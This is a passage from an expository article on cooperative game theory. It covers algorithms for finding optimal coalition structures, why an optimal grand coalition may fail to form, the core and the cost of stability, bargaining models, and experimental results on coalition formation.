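2. It moves to the most valuable structure on the list that it has not yet explored, even if that one is worth less than the best so far.
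3. It repeats these steps and remembers the best structure it has found.

In the six-player game, the program would continue past the structure worth 82. It could move to the grand coalition, even though that is worth only 78, and then find the two groups of three by splitting it. The full version also explores the structures between each new best structure and the previous one, and runs several searches at once.

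According to Taguelmimt and colleagues, exact algorithms can handle only around 30 players, while their program can handle thousands. They tested it on nine ways of generating coalition values, including models of disaster response and electric vehicle allocation, and it compared favourably with other methods. These tests suggest its structures are often good. But with 100 players and arbitrary coalition values, a program would have to examine 2⁹⁹ structures before it could guarantee any share of the optimum.

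### Games with a short description

The search can be much easier if the analyst knows more about the game than the value of each coalition. Aziz and de Keijzer show this for games with few types of player. Two players have the same type if replacing one with the other never changes a coalition's value. The six players in the communication example all have the same type, so six values instead of 63 describe the whole game.

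Suppose there are ten identical large delivery firms and ten identical small ones. A coalition's value then depends only on how many firms of each type it contains, so there are 120 values instead of 1,048,575. Dynamic programming can fill in a table with one entry for each combination, such as "four large and seven small", using fewer than 4,400 comparisons instead of 1.7 billion. With n firms of k types, the number of steps grows no faster than n²ᵏ, not counting the time to obtain the values.

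The analyst has to know the players' types in advance, because finding them can take as long as searching without them. Suppose a game has 20 players, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has more than ten members and 0 if it has fewer. Of the coalitions with exactly ten members, one is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0. The members of that one coalition are one type, and the remaining players are the other. To find it, the analyst has to try the 184,756 coalitions of ten one by one, which takes about 92,000 attempts on average.

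In many applications, the types are obvious. In a weighted voting game, players with the same weight have the same type. If players differ only in their skills and there are k skills, there are at most 2ᵏ types.

A voting game is much harder to solve if all the weights differ. Aziz and de Keijzer give a simple method that always forms at least half the maximum number of winning coalitions. It goes through the players in any order, adding each to the current coalition, and starts a new coalition once the current one's weight reaches the quota. If the quota is 10 and the players have weights 9, 9, 1 and 1, taken in that order, the method puts the first two players together and forms one winning coalition. Pairing each 9 with a 1 would form two.

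They also prove that no fast method can guarantee more than half of the optimum, unless fast methods exist for all NP-complete problems. When the quota is half the total weight, two disjoint coalitions can both win only if the weights split equally between them. A method that guaranteed more than half of the optimum would have to find such a split whenever one existed, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

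Other games are easy because finding the best structure reduces to a problem that fast algorithms already solve. Suppose each player owns one link in a network, and a coalition earns 1 if its links connect two particular towns. The best structure contains as many routes that share no links as possible, and a standard network-flow algorithm can find them.

A small change in a game can make the best coalition structure hard to find. Suppose each pair of players has a number, and a coalition is worth the sum of its pairs' numbers. The grand coalition is best if every number is positive, but finding the best structure is NP-hard when some numbers can be negative, perhaps because two players quarrel.

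*Sparse Probabilistic Coalition Structure Generation* (2026) also describes the general problem as NP-hard and closely related to set packing. Suppose several jobs each earn 1 and require a particular crew, and no worker can do two jobs at once. Finding the largest number of jobs the workers can do at the same time is a set packing problem. It is also a coalition structure generation problem in which each crew is worth 1 and every other coalition is worth 0.

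This is consistent with the speed of dynamic programming, because that speed is measured against a much longer description of the game. Given a full list of y coalition values, dynamic programming takes about y¹·⁶ steps. Computer scientists count that as fast because the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of the list's length. But a game with 40 workers and 50 possible jobs can be described by a list of only 50 crews, while dynamic programming would go through about a trillion coalitions.

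### When the values are not yet known

The experiments with 27 players started from a complete list of coalition values. Companies that want to cooperate rarely have one, and each value may require solving a planning problem. Lee and colleagues therefore put the choice of groups and every group's plan into one integer program. The solver first drops the whole-number requirements, which gives a total that no structure can exceed. It then searches until its best structure reaches that limit or time runs out.

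The method was tested on players who pooled budgets to choose among 50 items, with the pooling limit set at ½. For 16 players, the solver found the best structure and proved it optimal in about a minute and a half. For 18 players, it had not finished after 30 minutes, but its best structure was within 0.23% of the upper bound. For 30 players, it came within 0.8% of the bound in an hour.

A second version of the program also required each coalition to be able to divide its earnings so that no group of its members could earn more by leaving. With 30 players, this version calculated only 766 of the roughly 1.07 billion coalition values and came within 1% of the upper limit. Lee and colleagues used one example for each number of players and pooling limit, so other cases may be easier or harder.

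Knowing that a game is superadditive can save a lot of time, as their tests with full pooling show. The solver started from the grand coalition, which was optimal, but with 28 players it could not prove this within an hour, and its upper bound was still 0.02% too high. Superadditivity proves it for any number of players, because two coalitions that merge can still carry out both of their old plans.

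### When the hard work is inside the grand coalition

Even if the players know that the grand coalition is optimal, they still have to solve their joint planning problem to find out what it earns, v(N), and what it should do. Lee and colleagues' programs for individual coalitions were quick to solve in their tests, but in general even one such program can be NP-hard.

Finding the best structure and calculating coalition values can each be hard without the other being hard. Aziz and de Keijzer give the independent set game as an example where the best structure is obvious even though coalition values are hard to compute. Suppose some pairs of workers refuse to work together, and each coalition can run one team and earns 1 for each member on it. Finding the largest team that contains no such pair is NP-hard, so v(N) is hard to calculate. But each worker earns 1 alone, and no coalition can earn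 more than 1 per member, so it is optimal for every worker to stay alone.

Conitzer and Sandholm describe a game by listing only single players and those larger coalitions whose members earn more together than they could by splitting up. Any other coalition is worth the most its members can earn by splitting into listed ones. Every game described this way therefore equals its own superadditive cover, so it is superadditive and the grand coalition is optimal.

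To describe the six players in this way, the analyst would list single players at 8, pairs at 26, groups of three at 42 and groups of four at 56. The analyst would leave out groups of five, which earn 68, because a pair and a group of three earn the same total. The grand coalition is also left out. Its value rises from 78 to 84 because its members may work as separate teams, and calculating that value means finding the split into two groups of three.

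Aziz and de Keijzer note that calculating a coalition's value is NP-hard in Conitzer and Sandholm's games. In the crew example, if each crew on the list earns 1 and single workers earn 0, then v(N) is the largest number of jobs that the workers can do at once, so calculating it is the set packing problem again. The workers already know that they should all join the grand coalition, but to plan its work they still have to decide who joins which crew.

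## Why an optimal grand coalition may still not form

Players may fail to form the grand coalition even when they know that it is optimal and exactly how to run it. Aumann and Dreze give an example that they credit to Michael Maschler. Each of three identical players earns 0 alone, any two earn 8 together, and all three earn 9. The game is strictly superadditive, so the grand coalition is the only optimum.

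Suppose players 1 and 2 happen to meet without player 3. They can sign an agreement on the spot and take 4 each. If they invite player 3, the three will presumably split the 9 equally and get 3 each. Including player 3 raises the total by 1 but leaves players 1 and 2 with 1 less each.

Players 1 and 2 could instead offer player 3 a small share, say ½, and keep 4¼ each. Aumann and Dreze doubt that the pair would take the risk. Once in the negotiations, player 3 can offer either of them a better deal, which may break up the pair. All three can foresee this, so each has a reason to look for a single partner and settle quickly.

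### No stable way to divide 9

A division of v(N) is in the core if no coalition could earn more on its own, so payments of x₁, x₂ and x₃ have to satisfy every pair:

x₁ + x₂ ≥ 8, x₁ + x₃ ≥ 8 and x₂ + x₃ ≥ 8.

Adding these conditions counts each payment twice, so 2(x₁ + x₂ + x₃) ≥ 24, and the payments must total at least 12. The players have only 9 to divide, so the core is empty.

The same calculation applies to any superadditive game with three players. The core is non-empty exactly when the three pair values add up to no more than 2v(N). For the delivery firms, the pair values add up to 55 and 2v(N) is 60, so their core is non-empty. It includes the Shapley value.

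When the core is empty, someone can always make a tempting counter-offer. For example, if any two of three players can share 8, players 1 and 2 might agree to take 4 each. Player 3 can then offer 5 to player 1 and keep 3. Player 2 can respond by offering 4 to player 3 and keeping 4. This leaves out player 1, who can offer 5 to player 2. The bargaining can continue this way until two players sign a binding agreement.

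A pair is no more stable than the grand coalition here. The core can be extended to any coalition structure: a division of earnings is in the structure's core if each coalition shares out exactly what it earns and no possible coalition, including one that cuts across the existing groups, can earn more than its members now receive. Aumann and Dreze, who introduced this extension, prove that a structure's core, if non-empty, is the same as the core of the game's superadditive cover, in which each coalition can split into its most valuable parts. Airiau and Sen, in *On the stability of an Optimal Coalition Structure*, state that a structure has a non-empty core exactly when it is optimal and the cover has a non-empty core.

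Since a superadditive game is its own superadditive cover, an empty core for the grand coalition means an empty core for every other structure too. Another of Aumann and Dreze's theorems shows this quickly for Maschler's game. In the core of a structure, identical players who belong to different coalitions must receive the same amount. If players 1 and 2 form a pair, player 3 gets 0, so players 1 and 2 would each have to get 0 as well, which is impossible because they have 8 to divide between them.

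The theorem gives a more encouraging result for the three firms that need a coordinator, because their best structure, {A, B} and {C}, has a non-empty core. C keeps its 6. A must get at least 12, because A and C could earn 18 as a pair, and B must get at least 9, because B and C could earn 15. A and B have 22 to share, so any split that gives A between 12 and 13 is stable.

### Paying players to stay together

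An outsider who wants all the players to cooperate can offer them extra money on condition that nobody leaves. *The Cost of Stability in Coalitional Games* defines the cost of stability as the smallest such payment that makes the core non-empty. In Maschler's game it is 3, which raises the total from 9 to 12 and lets each player have 4. The outsider pays 3 to secure a merger that adds only 1 to what a pair earns. The players keep the 3, so it is not wasted, but a government might have better uses for the money.

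Charging players who leave would also work. With equal shares, a pair receives 6 but could earn 8 alone, so an exit fee of 2 on the pair removes its incentive to leave. In general, if a fee of ε on any departing coalition is enough, a subsidy of ε per player is also enough. Here that subsidy totals 6, twice what is needed.

For a superadditive game with n players and no negative values, the cost of stability is at most

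(√n − 1) × v(N).

The subsidy needed to keep the grand coalition together can exceed everything it earns. Suppose there are seven players, numbered 1 to 7, and a coalition earns 1 if it contains one of the teams 123, 145, 167, 246, 257, 347 or 356, and 0 otherwise. Any two teams share a member, so two disjoint coalitions can't both earn 1, and the game is superadditive. Each team must receive at least 1. Every player belongs to three of the seven teams, so adding up what the teams receive counts each player's payment three times, and the players need at least 7/3 in total. The grand coalition earns 1, so the subsidy has to be 4/3. A similar game with 993 players needs a subsidy of about 30 times v(N).

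When all players are alike, a smaller subsidy, equal to v(N), is always enough. Suppose each player receives 2v(N)/n, twice an equal share. If a coalition contains more than half the players, its members receive more than v(N), which is the most it could earn. If it contains between a third and half of them, there is room for a second coalition of the same size, so by superadditivity it earns at most v(N)/2, while its members receive at least two-thirds of v(N). The same reasoning covers smaller coalitions.

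The outside subsidy needed to hold a grand coalition together can be almost as large as the coalition's own earnings. Suppose 101 members of a parliament decide by simple majority how to share $1 billion. Any 51 of them can take the whole sum, so to keep every such group from breaking away, members must receive an average of at least 1/51 of $1 billion each, or $1.98 billion in total. The outsider would have to add $980 million, even though the full parliament earns no more than a bare majority could get alone.

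### Offers and counter-offers

An empty core rules out an agreement that nobody wants to leave, but it does not tell us which agreement players will reach. To predict that, economists specify who can make offers and when. Ray and Vohra (1999), in *A Theory of Endogenous Coalition Structures*, build on a model that Chatterjee and colleagues published in 1993:

1. One player proposes a coalition and a way to divide its earnings.
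2. The other members answer in turn. If all accept, they leave with their shares, and the remaining players carry on bargaining.
3. If somebody refuses, some time passes, and the first player who refused makes the next proposal.

A payoff received one round later is worth only δ times as much as the same payoff now, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Patient players have a δ close to 1.

In Maschler's game, let a be the amount a proposer can secure. A player who refuses an offer becomes the next proposer, which is worth δa today, so the proposer has to offer each partner δa. With one partner, a = 8 − δa. With two, a = 9 − 2δa. The solutions are

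a = 8/(1 + δ) for a pair and a = 9/(1 + 2δ) for all three.

The proposer prefers the pair whenever δ is above 1/7. If δ is 0.9, for example, the proposer gets 4.21 in a pair and 3.21 in the grand coalition. As the players become more patient, the pair's shares approach 4 each, as at Maschler's lunch. The third player can't prevent this, because the two partners agree immediately.

In Okada's 1996 model, each proposer is instead chosen at random. A player who refuses may be left out of the next proposal, so partners accept less. When players are very patient, the proposer gets about 5⅓ and the partner 2⅔. The pair forms whenever δ is at least 3/8, and the grand coalition forms for certain only if δ is 1/3 or less.

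In both models, the condition for the grand coalition to form at once, however patient the players are, is that

v(N)/n ≥ v(S)/s for every coalition S,

where s is the number of members of S. No smaller group may earn more per head than all the players together. If everyone always proposed the grand coalition, nobody would ever carry out a threat to form a smaller one. Patient players would then get almost equal shares, whatever their other opportunities. But if some coalition S earns more than its members' equal shares, a patient proposer in S does better by proposing S. Maschler's game fails the test, since the three players earn 3 per head and a pair earns 4.

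The condition is met exactly when equal division lies in the core. If all players are alike, equal division is in the core whenever the core is non-empty, but if they differ, it can fall outside the core even though other divisions are stable.

The delivery firms only just pass this test. Suppose they keep earning 10, 8 and 6 while they negotiate, so that they bargain only over the gain from cooperating. Together, the three firms would gain 6, or 2 each, while A and B alone would gain 4, also 2 each. If the grand coalition were worth 29 instead of 30, the gain would be 1.67 per firm. The core would still be non-empty, but A and B would have a reason to leave out C.

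How often A and B leave out C depends on the bargaining rules. If a firm that refuses a proposal makes the next one, and δ is 0.9, A and B form a pair whenever either of them goes first. They earn 28 with C outside, one less than the best total. If C goes first, the grand coalition forms, because C pays A and B what each could get from the other. If proposers are chosen at random and δ is still 0.9, A and B leave out C in about 8% of negotiations, and this share falls towards zero as the firms become more patient. A game that fails the test can therefore still end in the grand coalition, but that outcome is no longer certain.

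All these predictions assume that players ignore everything about earlier rounds except which coalitions have already left. In games with three or more players, many other outcomes are possible if players can reward or punish past behaviour. Ray and Vohra concede that there is no logically convincing way to rule those outcomes out, and treat the simpler strategies as an interesting case in their own right.

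### Whether a pair can reopen its agreement

The models also assume that agreements are final. Ray and Vohra's 2013 survey finds that inefficient outcomes are common when agreements are permanently binding, even if everyone is fully informed and any group may sign a contract. If players can renegotiate, they can reach an efficient outcome under some conditions, such as the absence of externalities.

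In Maschler's game, players 1 and 2 could sign an agreement for 4 each and then invite player 3 to join. Player 3 could no longer lure one of them away, because neither can leave without the other's consent. The three could then safely share the extra unit, perhaps by giving 4⅓ to each of the first two and ⅓ to player 3. The agreement between players 1 and 2 would then be a step towards the grand coalition, although player 3 would get far less than an equal share.

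Two players who meet and fail to agree are not necessarily wasting value. In Gul's 1989 model, players meet at random in pairs, and one can buy out the other. Gul claimed that when the equilibrium is efficient, patient players receive approximately their Shapley values. Hart and Levy (1999), in *Efficiency Does Not Imply Immediate Agreement*, gave a counterexample to one step of the argument. They showed that even in a strictly superadditive game, an equilibrium can be efficient when some meetings end without a deal.

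### Groupings kept for reasons outside the model

Players may also stay in separate groups because they care about something that the table of values omits. Aumann and Dreze give the example of academia, which is divided by country. They suggest that American universities could probably hire every professor in a small country like Israel and pay them considerably more. The existing division is inefficient in money terms, but the professors stay because they prefer to live at home.

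Aumann and Dreze give three reasons not to add this preference to the values: it may be hard to measure, professors may find it hard to convince their colleagues of it, and everyone may agree to keep it out of salary negotiations. They consider the last perhaps the most important, because counting attachment to home would penalise the people who feel it most.

Suppose three professors could earn 100, 90 and 80 abroad, while their own country has 210 to pay them. Aumann and Dreze apply the nucleolus, a rule that makes the largest complaint of any coalition as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. If the professors' foreign salaries don't depend on who else moves, each gets their foreign salary minus the same amount. The foreign salaries add up to 270, which is 60 more than the country has, so each professor gets 20 less than they would abroad, for salaries of 80, 70 and 60.

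Suppose the best-paid professor is so attached to home that an offer of 100 abroad is worth only 50 to them. If the values reflected this, the outside options would add up to 220 and the deduction would be 3.3. The attached professor would earn about 47, and the other two about 87 and 77. Colleagues might well think it unfair to cut someone's pay by 33 for being loyal. They can avoid this by treating the country as a fixed group and letting everyone cite their foreign offers in full.

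This account can explain why an apparently profitable merger does not happen, but it is hard to test because an analyst could make it fit almost any grouping by assuming the necessary unmeasured motives. Aumann and Dreze admit that they cannot say exactly which considerations determine the groups and which belong to the bargaining.

### What people do in the laboratory

In experiments, researchers set the coalition values and pay people according to the agreements they reach. In *Inefficiency and Social Exclusion in a Coalition Formation Game* (2005), Okada and Riedl used groups of three in which one person made a single take-it-or-leave-it offer to one or both of the others. The grand coalition always earned the most. Okada and Riedl's 1999 working paper reports that choosing a pair instead wasted between 6.7% and 30% of the total and left the third person with nothing. A huge majority of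 proposers still chose a pair, which excluded between a sixth and almost a third of all participants.

If everyone cared only about money, the grand coalition would form in this experiment, because responders would accept almost nothing and the proposer would keep nearly all of the larger sum. But people often reject offers they consider unfair. With Maschler's values, a proposer who has to pay each partner 3 keeps 5 from a pair but only 3 from the grand coalition. Responders who received an offer did not punish the proposer for excluding the third person.

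In *Equal division among the few*, Funaki, Sol and Willinger (2021) allowed counter-offers and chose values very close to Maschler's. A person alone earned 0, a pair earned 260 in total and all three together earned 300. The computer picked a proposer, who could suggest a pair or the full group, and after a refusal it picked somebody else. Groups changed after each of the 20 rounds. About 78% of groups ended with a pair.

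In a second version, they gave every player an extra 100 whatever happened. The share of pairs rose to 95%, even though the extra money should not affect the bargaining, because no agreement could change it. Funaki and colleagues suggest that people felt less guilty about leaving someone out when that person still got 100.

Players also formed pairs more often, relative to the grand coalition, as they gained experience. Without the extra 100, groups of three outnumbered pairs in the first round, but pairs were more common by the second and their share kept growing. Most proposers suggested a pair from the start, and those who suggested a group of three were refused more often. When all three did agree, they usually shared equally, as Aumann and Dreze had assumed they would if the pair invited the third player.

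### How the values affect the rate

In *The Core and the Equal Division Core in a Three-person Unstructured Bargaining*, Shinoda and Funaki (2025) compared ten games that differed in how much each pair of players could earn. Players A, B and C earned 120 if all three joined together, and each earned 0 alone. Students in Tokyo bargained by computer for up to five minutes, and anyone could make an offer at any time. In all, 120 groups played each game.

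| Values of AB, AC, BC | Core | Grand coalitions out of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 120, 100, 90 | Empty | 19 |
| 120, 100, 70 | Empty | 12 |
| 120, 100, 50 | Empty | 11 |
| 120, 100, 30 | Empty | 14 |
| 100, 90, 70 | Empty | 26 |
| 100, 90, 50 | One division | 31 |
| 100, 90, 30 | Larger | 31 |
| 90, 70, 50 | Larger | 63 |
| 90, 70, 30 | Larger | 51 |
| 70, 50, 30 | Largest | 109 |

The grand coalition formed in 14% of groups when the core was empty and in 48% when it was not. The first figure is a slightly unfair test, because in four of the five games with an empty core, A and B could earn the full 120 without C, so leaving C out did not reduce the total. The fifth game is a better test because every pair earned at least 20 less than the grand coalition. In that game, 22% of groups formed the grand coalition.

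Only the last game meets the per-head condition from the bargaining models. An equal split gives each player 40, so the condition requires that no pair earn more than 80. In that game, 91% of groups formed the grand coalition, compared with only 37% in the four other games with a non-empty core. A non-empty core is therefore far from enough for the grand coalition to form. The last game also has the largest core, so these data cannot separate the effect of equal division from that of core size.

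B and C often competed for A's partnership and rarely considered joining each other, although the theory assumes that people weigh every option. To partner with A, C sometimes accepted less than half of what B and C could have earned as a pair.

The stakes were small. Each unit was worth 3 yen, so A and B each gained only about 30 yen (some 20 US cents) by taking 50 units apiece instead of sharing 120 equally with C. With larger sums, people might exclude each other more readily, or they might try harder to reach an agreement that includes everybody.

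### Talking in public and in private

Shinoda and Funaki gave half of the groups a chat window in which everyone could read every message. These groups formed the grand coalition more often, even though participants wrote little. Keeping the same three people together for all ten rounds had no clear effect by itself, but it increased the effect of chat. Some of these groups used the chat to plan how they would share in later rounds, which gives players a reason not to exclude someone in the current round.

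Private conversations can have the opposite effect. Baron, Bowen and Nunnari found that private communication in committee bargaining led to more bare-majority coalitions and fewer that included everyone. This fits Maschler's lunch, where two players do well by talking before the third arrives.

Bolton, Chatterjee and McGinn (2003), in *How communication links influence coalition bargaining*, varied who could contact whom in a three-person negotiation. In one arrangement, everyone could send messages to one or both of the others. In another, two players could communicate only through the third. These restrictions strongly affected the results, though not always as existing theories predicted. They concluded that players with weak alternatives would benefit from restricted communication, especially if others had to communicate through them, while players with strong alternatives would do better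 negotiating in public, where others bid openly for their cooperation.

### Rules that help and rules that get in the way

Economists have designed bargaining procedures under which selfish, rational players should always form the grand coalition. *An experimental Nash program* (Chessa, Hanaki and colleagues, 2023) compared two of these procedures with much freer bargaining among four people. In one procedure, players take turns stating how much they want for joining a coalition. In the other, a randomly chosen player makes an offer to everyone else, and if anyone refuses, the proposer must leave with only what they could earn alone. In the freer versions, anyone could make or change a demand or an offer at any time for at least five minutes.

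The table shows how often the grand coalition formed in two of the games. In the first, all four players together earn 100 and no three earn more than 60. In the second, all four together earn 200, but players 2, 3 and 4 can earn 160 without player 1.

| Procedure | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Demands in turn | 48% | 13% |
| Free demands, no chat | 86% | 48% |
| Free demands, chat | 81% | 62% |
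| Offers in turn | 63% | 48% |
| Free offers, no chat | 77% | 52% |
| Free offers, chat | 93% | 74% |

The grand coalition formed less often in the second game under every procedure. In that game, splitting the grand coalition's value equally gives each player 50, while players 2, 3 and 4 can get 53 each by leaving out player 1. When players made demands in turn, more than half of the groups formed this three-player coalition.

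Free bargaining generally did better than the designed procedures, although the difference was not significant in every game. Chessa and colleagues attribute the better results to people's freedom to revise their offers until everyone was satisfied. In the designed procedures, the first player is chosen at random and in theory has a large advantage. When four players make demands in turn, the last can expect no more than their solo value. The shares are fair on average over all possible orders, but that gives a player drawn last little reason to accept the result.

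A strict procedure can still produce the grand coalition if it takes away the option of leaving. In 2012, Nash, Nagel, Ockenfels and Selten used the same ten games that Shinoda and Funaki later adopted. According to Shinoda and Funaki, participants in the 2012 experiment first voted for one of the three players to act as agent for all. The agent then divided the money, and the others could not refuse the division. Groups and roles stayed the same throughout, so a greedy agent risked punishment in later rounds. Nearly all groups formed the grand coalition, even in games with an empty core, and more than half of those groups shared the money equally.
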